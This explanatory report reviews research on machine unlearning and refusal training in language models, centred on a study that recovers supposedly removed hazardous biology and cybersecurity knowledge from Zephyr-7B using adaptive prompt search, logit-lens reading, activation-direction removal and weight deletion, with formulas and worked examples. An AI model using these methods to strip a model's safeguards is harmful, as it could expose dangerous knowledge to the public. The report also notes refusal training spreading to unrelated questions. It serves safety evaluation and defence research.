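# Recovering hazardous knowledge from unlearned and safety-tuned language models

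## What unlearning is supposed to do and how it is tested

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more harmful, from a trained language model without retraining it from scratch. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked models treated with two prominent unlearning methods and recovered most of the supposedly lost knowledge, so it had still been in the models.

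Jakub Łucki, Florian Tramèr and Javier Rando at ETH Zurich did this study with Boyi Wei, Yangsibo Huang and Peter Henderson at Princeton. They first posted it in September 2024, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2025. The study matters because unlearning had looked like the answer to a known weakness of the usual safeguard, which trains a model to refuse dangerous requests but does not remove the hazardous knowledge.

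### Where a model keeps what it knows

A language model calculates its output using adjustable numbers called weights. Zephyr-7B, the small open model on which Łucki and colleagues ran their tests, has about seven billion of them. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more probable. The weights stay fixed after training ends. The model has no database to consult, so whatever it can tell a user about virology without looking anything up comes from its weights.

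Activations are the numbers a model computes, layer by layer, as it processes a prompt and produces an answer. They differ for every text, and the last layer turns them into a probability for each possible next token. Altering the activations during a run changes the output of that run but not the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an existing model further on a small amount of data, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training.

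Hazardous knowledge gets into the weights because developers train on trillions of tokens collected from the internet, and Łucki and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to filter out everything dangerous. The dangerous material also doesn't look illicit. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used research papers from PubMed, the public index of biomedical literature, to represent what a model should forget about biology. They write that routine online sources give a low-skilled person access to most of the material that could help an outsider obtain or release a pathogen. Much of that material is also useful to people who make vaccines or gene therapies.

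The usual safeguard is refusal training, in which developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals until it is likely to refuse. This training does not reward the model for losing the hazardous knowledge. A small change to the weights that steers the first few words towards an apology can satisfy the training and leave the knowledge intact. Users have found many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer despite its refusal training, and those answers must draw on knowledge the model still has. For example, Li and colleagues asked Yi-34B, an open model, one biology question and one cybersecurity question, and it refused both. An automated search for a string of characters to add to the prompt then got the model to answer both in fewer than 50 steps.

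Unlearning targets the hazardous knowledge itself. Li and colleagues argue that if it works, a jailbreak gains the attacker nothing, because the model has no dangerous knowledge left to reveal. This argument holds only if the knowledge has been removed from the weights, so that anyone who wants it back has to teach it to the model again. Suppressed knowledge is still in the weights and only fails to show in normal use. Researchers can't tell removal from suppression with ordinary prompts, so much depends on how they define success and test for it.

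### Two standards of success

Unlearning grew out of privacy law. Under rules such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can ask a company to erase their data, but deleting it from a database does little if a model has already memorised it. The company could train a new model on everything except that person's records. Because retraining is expensive, researchers instead used it as the standard for judging other methods. Under this classical standard, which Łucki and colleagues trace to Cao and Yang in 2015 and Bourtoule and colleagues in 2021, unlearning succeeds when the treated model is indistinguishable from one retrained without the target data.

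This makes sense for privacy requests. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) calls privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because a request concerns specific, identifiable data. But nobody can list every sentence on the internet that bears on hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more transmissible, so nobody can say exactly which texts should be left out of the hypothetical retrained model's training data.

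Researchers can test whether the treated model is indistinguishable from the retrained one by comparing their outputs, but Łucki and colleagues object that a language model's outputs may show no sign of knowledge that its weights still store. Their example is a method called Embedding-Corrupted Prompts, which puts a detector in front of the model. When the detector recognises a forbidden topic, the system scrambles the input before the model processes it. At the time, this method had the best published scores on the field's standard benchmark. Łucki and colleagues accept the scores but decline to call the method unlearning, because the weights are unchanged and the detector acts as a content filter.

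So they propose a stricter test for safety purposes. Unlearning has failed if there is even one way to bring back significant accuracy on the hazardous questions under either of two conditions:

- the tester leaves the weights untouched; or
- the tester does change the weights, but only by training on data with little or no mutual information with the target knowledge (data, that is, from which one could learn next to nothing about the target).

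Both conditions are meant to rule out the defense that the model learned the answers from the test itself. If a model starts answering questions about dangerous pathogens while its weights stay unchanged, it has learned nothing lasting from the test, so the knowledge must have been there already. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles about unrelated subjects does change the weights, but those articles could hardly have supplied the answers. Fine-tuning on the hazardous texts themselves falls outside the standard because the model might have learned the answers from them.

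By this standard, one successful recovery is enough to show that an unlearning method suppressed the knowledge, but no number of failed attempts can rule out that somebody will find a recovery method that works. The standard is also imprecise, because Łucki and colleagues put no number on "significant", and what counts as "little" mutual information is a matter of judgment when the training text is, say, general biology. A critic could argue that general biology helps with questions about viruses, and would then give more weight to recoveries that involve no training, or training on entirely unrelated text.

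Other researchers ask for less. Barez and colleagues say that a system after unlearning should neither exhibit nor retain the unwanted knowledge, but a few lines later they describe the task as deliberately suppressing or removing it. Because the field uses "unlearning" for both suppression and removal, two groups can each report success and mean different things.

### What WMDP measures

Nearly every number in this literature comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test used to measure whether knowledge has been removed. Li and colleagues built it with a large group of academics and technical consultants, at a cost of more than $200,000, and presented it in 2024. It has 3,668 four-option questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Łucki and colleagues used only the biology and cybersecurity questions. Li and colleagues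 had also left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

The word "proxy" is there because a public exam about weapons cannot contain the secrets of weapons. The question writers therefore aimed at knowledge that comes before the dangerous part, sits next to it or forms a component of it. Research on enhancing known pathogens, for instance, is a precursor to designing new ones, so a model that has lost the first should have lost much of the second. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the authors threw out any that a specialist flagged as sensitive. (Whether a score on such questions tracks real danger is a dispute of its own.)

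The questions come with two sets of texts. The forget set holds texts whose content the model should lose, which are the papers used to write the questions for biology and GitHub passages about offensive techniques for cybersecurity. The retain set holds texts whose content the model should keep, such as papers on general biology. Li and colleagues did not let their unlearning method see the exam questions. The method has to remove knowledge of a whole field using only a sample of it, including facts that the sample never mentions, whereas a privacy method can work from a list of the items to delete.

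A model that had lost its general abilities would also score poorly on WMDP, so researchers pair it with MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions on 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, with roughly 14,000 questions according to *ICCU* (2026). Good unlearning should lower WMDP accuracy towards 25%, the score for blind guessing, and leave MMLU accuracy about where it was. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) still measures unlearning by accuracy on both benchmarks, and still uses Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023.

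A model that refuses to answer a question may still contain the knowledge being tested, so scoring its written reply could miss that knowledge. At the point where the answer should come, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Łucki and colleagues compare only the probabilities of A, B, C and D, and record the letter with the highest. Suppose a model assigns 97% to the first word of an apology, 1.5% to B and 0.5% to each of the other three letters. A user would see an apology, but the tester records B, and the model gets the point if B is correct. Li and colleagues scored their models in the same way.

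Even with this rule, a model can score low without losing the knowledge, because training may lower the probability of the correct letter itself. Something like this happened when Łucki and colleagues used refusal training to make a comparison model, with the correct options as the examples to avoid. The model scored 27.9% on the biology questions, a little lower than either of the unlearned models, so by the exam alone ordinary refusal training would count as the best unlearning in the study.

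That result affects how to interpret a low score. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with an attack, though a high score does not make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows. The inference from a low score is reasonable unless developers trained the model specifically to score low. *ICCU* describes the benchmark as measuring whether a model "can be prevented from disclosing" dangerous information, and by that description suppressing the knowledge would be enough. To get evidence that the knowledge was removed, evaluators have to intervene on the model and then run the benchmark again.

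### How much came back

When a score rises after such a test, the size of the rise means little without the two scores around it. A convenient summary is the recovered share, the part of the lost accuracy that the test brings back:

recovered share = (score after the test − unlearned score) / (original score − unlearned score)

For example, a hypothetical model scores 65% on the biology questions. Unlearning lowers its score to 30%, a loss of 35 points. After some test it scores 58%, a gain of 28 points, so the recovered share is 28/35, or 80%. A share of zero means that the test recovered nothing, and 100% means that the model scores as high as it did before unlearning. Chance can push the figure slightly above 100%. Łucki and colleagues report plain accuracies, so the recovered shares given here and below were calculated for this report from published scores.

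On a four-option exam, correcting for lucky guesses does not change the measure, provided that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If it knows a fraction *k* of the answers, its expected score is 0.25 + 0.75*k*. When three such scores go into the formula, the 0.25 cancels within each difference and the 0.75 cancels between numerator and denominator, leaving the same ratio in terms of *k*. However, the share still compares totals, so a share of 80% does not guarantee that the model gets the same questions right as before.

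The recovered share is also more sensitive to measurement error when unlearning lowered the score only slightly. In Li and colleagues' experiments, unlearning lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 63.7% to 31.2% on biology, a gap of 32.5 points, and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity, a gap of 15.8. An error of two points in the score after a recovery attempt therefore shifts the recovered share by about 6 percentage points on biology and by nearly 13 on cybersecurity. Łucki and colleagues give their main results for biology largely because the gap on cybersecurity is far smaller and the results there are more volatile.

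### Who can do what to a model

How alarming a recovery is depends on who could carry it out. The least powerful attacker can only send prompts through a chat service or programming interface and receive text, sometimes with token probabilities. The weights stay on the company's servers. A customer of a fine-tuning service has more power, because they can upload examples and have the company train a private copy of the model on them. The customer changes the weights without ever holding them, and the company can inspect the examples or treat the copy afterwards. The most powerful attacker has the weights and can fine-tune on any text and read or alter the activations during a run. For an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and change, this attacker could be anyone. If the developer later regrets the release, it cannot recall the copies.

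Li and colleagues proposed both WMDP and Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which disturbs a model's activations on hazardous text and is one of the two unlearning methods that Łucki and colleagues attacked. Li and colleagues had closed models in mind, where attackers send prompts. Their scheme also covers customers who fine-tune the model, because the company applies unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before it serves the model. With an open-weight model, an attacker can change the model after unlearning.

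Li and colleagues also tested that case. They unlearned the cybersecurity material from Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set, and the performance returned. They concluded that RMU does not reduce the risk from open models. They give two different accounts of what RMU does inside a model. They first argue that it does more than hide the information superficially, since simple classifiers trained on the activations could not pick out the right answers. They later concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", as it changes only three of the model's layers.

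Łucki and colleagues assumed the most powerful attacker, one who can change the weights and activations and also has the original model from before unlearning, or an equivalent. The last assumption is generous to the attacker, because a developer who releases an unlearned model need not release the original. They respond that fine-tuning the unlearned model can produce a usable substitute, and they developed versions of some of their tests that don't need the original. They acknowledge that RMU was intended for a different setting, but justify their choice because access to the weights can show whether the knowledge is still there and because capable open models are becoming more common.

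Recovering knowledge by using a model's weights shows that the knowledge was still in them, which contradicts any claim that it was removed. It doesn't show that someone with only chat access could do the same, so it leaves largely open how well the unlearning method protects a model that a company runs on its own servers.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Computer security researchers give a defence little credit for stopping attacks that existed before it. In adaptive testing, they usually let the attacker study the defence in full, work out why it stops the known attacks, and design a new attack with that in mind. Machine learning researchers adopted this practice after seeing defences fail for image classifiers, which could be fooled by small, deliberate changes to a picture. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past ten published methods for detecting such pictures, and in 2020 Tramèr,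 later one of the authors at ETH Zurich, published with Carlini and others on adaptive attacks against more defences.

The same reasoning applies to unlearning. Barez and colleagues point out that knowledge can be drawn out of a model in many ways, so a fixed set of measures misses other failures. They consider simple scores useful for tracking progress but unsuitable when safety depends on the unlearning. However, the results of adaptive testing depend on the tester's skill. A method that survives may be sound, or its attackers may not have understood it well enough, which makes it difficult to rank methods by how well they held up.

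Li and colleagues tested RMU with an automated prompt search that had overcome Yi-34B's refusals on two questions within 50 steps. They ran the search on the same questions after applying RMU to the model. It still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing, which they took as a sign of resilience. Łucki and colleagues noticed that RMU works by adding noise to a model's activations, and that such noise disrupts this kind of search. The search may therefore have failed because of the noise, whether or not the model still had the knowledge. When they adapted the search to the noise and ran it on Zephyr-7B, the model regained much of its lost accuracy without any change to its weights.

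## How RMU, NPO and refusal training change a model

RMU fills a model's activations with noise because its training objective rewards noise. Łucki and colleagues compared it on Zephyr-7B with Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a general-purpose unlearning method, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model to refuse. All three fine-tune the model to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the behaviour its trainers want, but each calculates that loss differently. Knowledge can survive training if removing it would not lower the loss. The comparison is still relevant because *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses RMU and NPO as the methods to beat on WMDP.

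### RMU: scrambling the activations

Li and colleagues found that when an early layer produces unusually large activations, the later layers have trouble processing them. RMU makes this happen on hazardous text only. Its loss has a forget term and a retain term, both calculated at one early layer. Let *h*(t) be the activations that the model in training produces there for a token t, and *h*₀(t) the activations that the original model produces:

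RMU loss = mean over hazardous text of ‖*h*(t) − *c*·*u*‖² + *α* × mean over other text of ‖*h*(t) − *h*₀(t)‖²

The vector *u* is a list of random numbers, scaled to length 1, which the trainers draw once and keep fixed. The number *c* sets the length of the target vector *c*·*u*, and *α* sets the weight of the retain term. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. The forget term therefore shrinks as the activations on hazardous text approach a single meaningless point, and the retain term shrinks as the activations on other text approach their original values.

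This example uses two numbers per token, though a real layer produces thousands. If *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10, the target is (6, 8). For some token in a virology paper, the original model produces (1, 2), which gives a forget term of (1 − 6)² + (2 − 8)² = 61. After some training, the model produces (4, 6) for the same token, and the term falls to (4 − 6)² + (6 − 8)² = 8. The activation for a token in an encyclopedia article has drifted from (3, 1) to (3, 1.5), which gives a retain term of 0.25. If *α* is 10, the total loss is 8 + 10 × 0.25 = 10.5, compared with 61 at the start.

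If training fully minimized the forget term, this layer's activation would be exactly (6, 8) for every token of every hazardous text. The later layers would then receive the same input whatever the text was about, and nobody could recover the question or its answer from this layer's activations. If someone recovers answers there, training must have stopped short of the minimum.

The toy model moved (1, 2) only part of the way to the target, by exactly five units in the direction of *u*. Suppose it moves a second hazardous token from (2, 1) in the same way, to (5, 5). Both tokens are now much closer to the target, but the difference between them is unchanged, and anyone who worked out the shift could subtract it.

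Even perfectly minimizing the RMU loss would not remove hazardous knowledge from the whole model. Li and colleagues adjust the weights in only three of Zephyr's 32 layers, so any such knowledge stored in later layers would remain in their weights, though hazardous prompts could no longer reach it. The loss has no term that rewards erasing it.

In practice, no model can bring both terms to zero, because a language model processes text from left to right. A paper on a dangerous virus and an encyclopedia article can open with the same few words, and the activations for those words cannot equal both the random target and their original values. At best, the model can leave the activations roughly unchanged until a word reveals the topic, and then disturb them.

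This is close to what Łucki and colleagues saw when they examined the published RMU model. They fed it a multiple-choice question containing the word "virulence" and compared the activations of its tokens by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. From the token "vir" onwards, nearly all the activations at the last altered layer had similarities above 0.8 with one another. The tokens before it looked quite different, and the original model showed no such jump. The authors compare RMU to a step function: once the model has met a hazardous word, the noise stays for the rest of the prompt. (The detailed picture comes from one question, though a wider sample of hazardous and harmless text also fell into two almost separate groups.)

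A similarity above 0.8 is high, but a perfect minimum would give 1, and the remaining difference can carry information. In the toy example, (4, 6) and (5, 5) have a similarity of 0.98 and are still easy to tell apart.

The switch also responds to words, regardless of the user's intentions. When Łucki and colleagues asked the RMU model how to protect themselves from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer", produced meaningless phrases and finally repeated fragments. Questions about viruses or pathogens had the same effect. The researchers suspect a feedback loop in which a mildly suspicious word in the question leads the model to write more such words, each of which adds noise. Supplying the first part of a correct answer did not help the model recover.

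A user who asks an RMU model about a dangerous topic gets gibberish instead of the apology a refusal-trained model would give. Gibberish looks more like ignorance than a refusal does, but the RMU loss produces it by disturbing the model's activations, whether or not the knowledge is gone.

The random direction has no meaning. An earlier version of the method pushed activations towards a direction meant to resemble a novice's, until Li and colleagues found that the gain came from making the activations larger and that a random direction worked just as well. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises this kind of disturbance as "unstructured, feature-agnostic" because it does not target the features of the activations that carry the hazardous knowledge.

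The damage to neighbouring subjects fits that criticism. In Li and colleagues' tests, RMU lowered Zephyr's MMLU accuracy only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but that is an average over 57 subjects, and some fell much further. Accuracy on virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about what guessing would score, and on computer security it fell from 65.0% to 45.0%. College biology lost about five points. This is partly because the retain set consists of Wikipedia articles, so the retain term does little to protect introductory virology. Li and colleagues had collected general biology papers for the retain set, but RMU worked better when the texts to keep were very different from the texts to forget.

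RMU behaves similarly to Embedding-Corrupted Prompts (ECO), an input-scrambling filter that Łucki and colleagues refused to count as unlearning because it leaves the weights unchanged. In their view, the noise only disguises a refusal. ECO also shifts the problem to defending its detector, a separate, smaller language model. Anyone who holds the weights can run the main model without that detector. RMU builds its detector into the weights, so it can't be left out in the same way, and testing is needed to determine whether the model still has the knowledge.

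### NPO: making the right answer unlikely

NPO works on the model's outputs. It grew out of gradient ascent, the most obvious way to make a model forget, which runs ordinary training with the sign reversed on the forget set, so that the right tokens become less probable. If *p* is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer *y* after a question *x*, then

gradient ascent loss = mean over the forget set of log *p*(*y*|*x*)

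This is meant to roughly undo the original learning. But the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero, so training never reaches an end point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed on a simple classifier that the updates to the weights do not fade once the model has stopped predicting the answer. On a language model, general ability quickly dropped to zero and the output turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

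Their remedy compares *p* with *p*₀, the probability that the original model gives to the same answer. Writing *r* for the ratio *p*/*p*₀,

NPO loss = (2/*β*) × mean over the forget set of log(1 + *r*ᵝ)

where *β* is a positive number that the trainers choose. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient, which determines how the weights move, is the gradient for gradient ascent multiplied by 2*r*ᵝ/(1 + *r*ᵝ) for each example. With *β* = 1 the multiplier is 1 at the start, when *r* = 1. Once the model gives the answer a tenth of its original probability, the multiplier is 0.18, and at a hundredth it is 0.02. Examples that the model has already stopped producing therefore hardly affect the weights any more. As *β* approaches zero the multiplier approaches 1 for every example, and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

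Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple logistic model, the distance between the weights and their starting point grows linearly with the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

They then tested NPO on a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, which a model had first learned through fine-tuning. When the task was to forget a tenth of the authors, NPO with an added retain loss was the only method that came statistically close to a model retrained without them and also kept most of the model's general ability. The retain loss protected the rest of the model, and up to a point, giving it more weight also improved the forgetting, which surprised the researchers. They conjecture that it preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts, so the model writes fluent sentences with the wrong details.

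Forgetting twenty made-up people is a much narrower task than forgetting a branch of biology. When Łucki and colleagues applied NPO by itself to hazardous knowledge, their models soon collapsed. They therefore used the version with a retain loss:

full NPO loss = NPO loss + *α* × mean over the retain set of −log *p*(*y*|*x*)

The added term is ordinary training on the answers the model should keep, and *α* again sets its weight.

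The NPO loss falls as the model becomes less likely to give particular answers to particular questions. It doesn't specify what the model should answer instead. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes that NPO, unlike DPO, needs no preferred response. The loss also doesn't constrain the activations, so the model can lower it either by losing the fact or by computing the right answer as before and then not writing it.

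NPO's similarity to gradient ascent does not establish how much knowledge it removes. Łucki and colleagues consider the similarity an advantage, since gradient ascent reverses the process by which the model learned. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes instead that gradient ascent starts a new path rather than retracing the original training, and leaves the model's internal representations largely intact. The survey has the better argument, because the model has since learned a great deal else with the same weights, so reversing the sign of the loss does not restore their earlier values. Experiments are still needed to determine how much knowledge survives in a given NPO model.

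### DPO: preferring a refusal

DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. For each hazardous question, Łucki and colleagues made one of 80 stock refusals the preferred response and the correct answer the rejected one. For harmless questions they did the opposite, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. Researchers usually write the loss with a logistic function, but for hazardous questions it is equivalent to

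DPO loss = (1/*β*) × mean of log(1 + (*r*(answer)/*r*(refusal))ᵝ)

where each *r* is again the probability in the trained model divided by the probability in the original. If one fixes *r*(refusal) at 1 and doubles the result, this is the NPO loss, which is how Zhang and colleagues arrived at NPO.

The DPO loss depends only on how much training changes the ratio between the probability of the refusal and that of the correct, dangerous answer. With *β* = 1, the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. It falls to about 0.01 if training makes the refusal 100 times more likely and leaves the answer's probability unchanged, or if it makes the answer 100 times less likely and leaves the refusal's probability unchanged. In the first case, the dangerous answer is as likely as it was before training, although the model now usually refuses.

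The refusals can also depend on superficial cues. Chat models normally receive prompts wrapped in markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Łucki and colleagues trained an early DPO model only on prompts with these markers. It scored 28.7% on the biology questions with the markers and 46.8% without them. The questions and weights were the same both times, so training had not removed the knowledge behind at least 18 percentage points of correct answers. Training only on prompts without markers produced the opposite weakness, so they put markers on half of the training examples for their final DPO and NPO models.

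### The scores before any attack

Łucki and colleagues trained separate NPO and DPO models for biology and for cybersecurity, whereas the RMU model covers both. These are the accuracies they report before any attempt at recovery, in percent, with each MMLU score belonging to the model in the column to its left:

| Protection | WMDP biology | MMLU | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
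| None | 64.4 | 58.1 | 42.6 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 29.9 | 57.1 | 27.7 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.1 | 32.7 | 55.2 |
| DPO | 27.9 | 49.7 | 33.5 | 55.0 |

(The biology scores before and after RMU differ by about a point from those that Li and colleagues measured. Formatting matters about as much: with chat markers, Łucki and colleagues measured 63.5% and 31.7%.)

The three protections look about equally effective on biology, where the models score within two points of each other and a few points above guessing. They differ more in their effect on general knowledge. MMLU scores fell by one point with RMU, six with NPO and more than eight with DPO. Since guessing already scores 25%, the DPO model lost about a quarter of the general knowledge that MMLU could detect.

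Its refusals also spread beyond biology. The DPO model for biology scored 33.5% on the cybersecurity questions, as low as the DPO model trained on cybersecurity, and 28.6% on the chemistry questions, where Li and colleagues had measured 45.8% for unprotected Zephyr. Its training had included no hazardous questions from either field. The most likely explanation is that it had learned to avoid right answers to dangerous-looking exam questions in general. RMU left the chemistry score unchanged at 45.8% in Li and colleagues' tests.

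The unprotected model scored only 42.6% on cybersecurity, so its score had less room to fall. RMU lowered it by 14.9 points, NPO by 9.9 and DPO by 9.1, compared with drops of about 35 points on biology. Because the cybersecurity drops are so small, a two-point error in a later score would shift the estimated share of the loss recovered by about 20 percentage points for NPO and 22 for DPO. The authors therefore base their conclusions on biology.

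The models were also trained on different kinds of data. RMU used scientific papers and GitHub passages. NPO and DPO need questions with answers, so Łucki and colleagues had an OpenAI model write four-option questions, like those in the WMDP exam, from the WMDP texts. For biology, those texts include papers that were also used to write the exam's own questions. The NPO and DPO models were therefore trained to answer incorrectly, or refuse, questions very similar to those on the test, so their low scores are weaker evidence than RMU's that the underlying knowledge was lost.

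Łucki and colleagues used the RMU model that Li and colleagues had published, so careless training by the attackers cannot explain a weak RMU result. They trained the NPO and DPO models themselves, after what they call a limited search for good settings. Their NPO results therefore apply to one implementation, and a more experienced team might preserve more general ability or make the knowledge harder to recover. Any ranking of the methods needs the same caution. If attackers recover less knowledge from the NPO model than from the RMU model, part of the reason may be that NPO training did more overall damage, as the model's lower MMLU score suggests. Such damage is hard to distinguish from successful unlearning.

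## Tests that add no knowledge to the model

A recovered exam score is evidence of suppression only if the test itself taught the model nothing. Not every recovery in the literature meets that condition. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, show that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model, and then nobody can say how much of the regained accuracy was there before. Łucki and colleagues ran four tests that largely avoid this problem. They read answers from the model's middle layers, removed one direction from its activations, deleted a small part of its weights, and put an optimized piece of text in front of the questions. These are the resulting accuracies on the biology questions in percent, with the recovered share in brackets:

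| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading the middle layers | 31.8 (6%) | 38.6 (26%) | 48.2 (56%) |
| Removing a direction | 64.7 (101%) | 45.1 (45%) | 50.7 (62%) |
| Deleting weights | 54.0 (70%) | 40.4 (31%) | 50.4 (62%) |
| Optimized text before the question | 53.9 (70%) | 46.0 (47%) | 49.0 (58%) |

The unprotected model scores 64.4%. A score on 1,273 questions has a standard error of up to 1.4 percentage points, or about 4 points of recovered share, so small differences in the table mean little.

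### Reading answers from the middle layers

Each layer of a language model adds its results to the values in a list of activations, and the model's last step turns the final version of that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because the list's length stays the same, a tester can apply the last step early, after layer 10 or layer 20, to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. This technique, called the logit lens, changes nothing in the model. Łucki and colleagues applied it after every layer, compared the scores for A, B, C and D, and reported the layer with the highest accuracy.

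In the original Zephyr, the correct letter becomes readable at layer 19 of 32. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in two other open models, using a refined version of the lens. The probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen3-8B. The letter emerges well before the output in these models, so later layers could still suppress it.

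The DPO model still seems to compute many correct answers that it doesn't output. Its best middle layer scored 48.2%, while its output scored 27.9%. The RMU model's best layer scored only 1.9 points above its output, a gain small enough to expect from picking the best of 32 noisy readings. In prompts with chat markers, its best layer and its output both scored 31.7%.

(Łucki and colleagues write in their discussion of the results that the DPO model reached 56% on this test, but their table has 48.2%. At 56% the recovered share would be 77%. The DPO model gives up the most on this test either way.)

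By this measure both unlearning methods do better than refusal training, and RMU looks almost perfect, probably because it intervenes early. The noise is in the activations by layer 7, and the answer normally becomes readable around layer 19, so the later layers never receive the input needed to compute it. A tester who reads only the activations then finds no answer, whether or not the weights still contain it. The same limitation applies to Li and colleagues' classifiers, which also read the activations and failed to find the answers.

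The most favourable independent verdict on RMU comes from *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, which reports tests of eight methods on three families of models, using the models' outputs, the probabilities behind those outputs, and probes of the activations. RMU was robust, while another method, Erasure of Language Memory, allowed 57.3% accuracy once the testers added filler text in another language. These results fit the logit-lens figures well. But tests of this kind leave RMU's noise flowing through the model, and without removing it, testers can't determine whether an answer is gone from the weights or the noise is keeping the model from computing it.

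### Removing one direction

The method for doing so comes from research on refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model they found a single direction in the activations that controlled refusal. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

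A direction in this sense is a list of numbers as long as the activation itself. Erasing it means subtracting, from every activation, the part that points that way:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*r*) *r*

Here *h* is the activation, *r* is the direction scaled to length 1, and *h*·*r* is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, which measures how far *h* extends along *r*. The operation is called orthogonalization because the result is at right angles to *r*.

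Łucki and colleagues tested whether unlearning also depends on such a direction. They ran the same hazardous questions through the original and the unlearned model and averaged each model's activations. The difference between the two averages is the direction in which unlearning shifted the activations. They calculated this direction separately for each layer and erased it from that layer's activations as the unlearned model ran.

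The toy model with two numbers per token shows why this can work. Training had moved one token from (1, 2) to (4, 6) and another from (2, 1) to (5, 5). The average moved from (1.5, 1.5) to (4.5, 5.5), a difference of (3, 4). Scaled to length 1, this difference is (0.6, 0.8), the random vector *u* that the trainers had not disclosed. The activation (4, 6) has a component of 4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.2 along *u*, and subtracting 7.2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.32, 0.24). Removing the component along *u* from the original activation (1, 2) also leaves (−0.32, 0.24). For the other token, both the original and the disturbed activation end at (0.8, −0.6). The subtraction therefore removes the disturbance and keeps the two tokens distinct.

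The tester doesn't need to know how far training pushed each token. If it had pushed the second one only half as far, to (3.5, 3), erasing the direction would still leave (0.8, −0.6). But erasing the direction also removes whatever each activation originally held along it, which is one of two dimensions in the toy model and one of thousands in a real layer.

The operation also does not give the model answers. It erases the same direction for every question, so it cannot supply C as the answer to one question and A as the answer to the next. It would recover nothing if RMU had reached its goal, because erasing the direction from the target (6, 8) leaves (0, 0) for every token.

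After this treatment, the RMU model scored 64.7% on the biology questions, slightly above the original model's 64.4%. Its MMLU score barely changed, from 57.1% to 57.3%, so the treatment had not made it better at exams in general. The treatment restored all the knowledge that the biology questions can measure, without any training. This result, the clearest in the study, shows that the published RMU model still contained that knowledge, at least as far as multiple-choice questions can test it.

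#### How an earlier test fell short

In July 2024, Arditi and Chughtai reported an earlier, less decisive version of this experiment in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, based on a few days' work on the same RMU model. They compared activations only at the last token of each prompt, extracted one "junk" direction for biology and one for cybersecurity, and erased these directions throughout the model. This recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy on biology and about 45% on cybersecurity. Łucki and colleagues measured a biology accuracy of 54.2% with this approach, which is 70% of the loss recovered and agrees with the earlier result.

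Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU has a shallow effect, which fills the activations with noise, and a deeper one, which leaves knowledge inaccessible even after the noise is gone. They guessed that training had repurposed some of the model's components, so that parts once used for hazardous knowledge now produced noise, but their preliminary checks were inconclusive.

Two months later, with a separate direction for every layer, the recovered share rose from 70% to 101% on biology. On cybersecurity it came to 93%. Most of what had looked like deep unlearning was therefore a limitation of the earlier test. The episode is a good reason to distrust any claim that the part of the knowledge a test fails to recover must have been removed. (One of RMU's developers replied under the note that they were no longer sure whether RMU should count as an unlearning method, or how to separate unlearning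 from robust refusal.)

#### Without the original model

An attacker may have only the unlearned model, so Łucki and colleagues also calculated the directions from that model alone, by comparing its activations on hazardous questions and on harmless text. The RMU model then scored 52.5% or 54.6%, depending on the harmless text, for recovered shares of 66% and 72%. Its MMLU score fell by three to five points. This result is clearly weaker, but still a large recovery for an attacker with only the released model.

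The NPO model scored higher without the original model than with it, reaching 49.4% with one of the harmless texts, which recovered 57% of the loss. The main table's 45.1% is therefore not an upper limit for NPO. For DPO, Łucki and colleagues report 50.7% in their main table for the version that uses the original model, but 56.1% in an appendix for what appears to be the same test, so the recovered share is between 62% and 77%.

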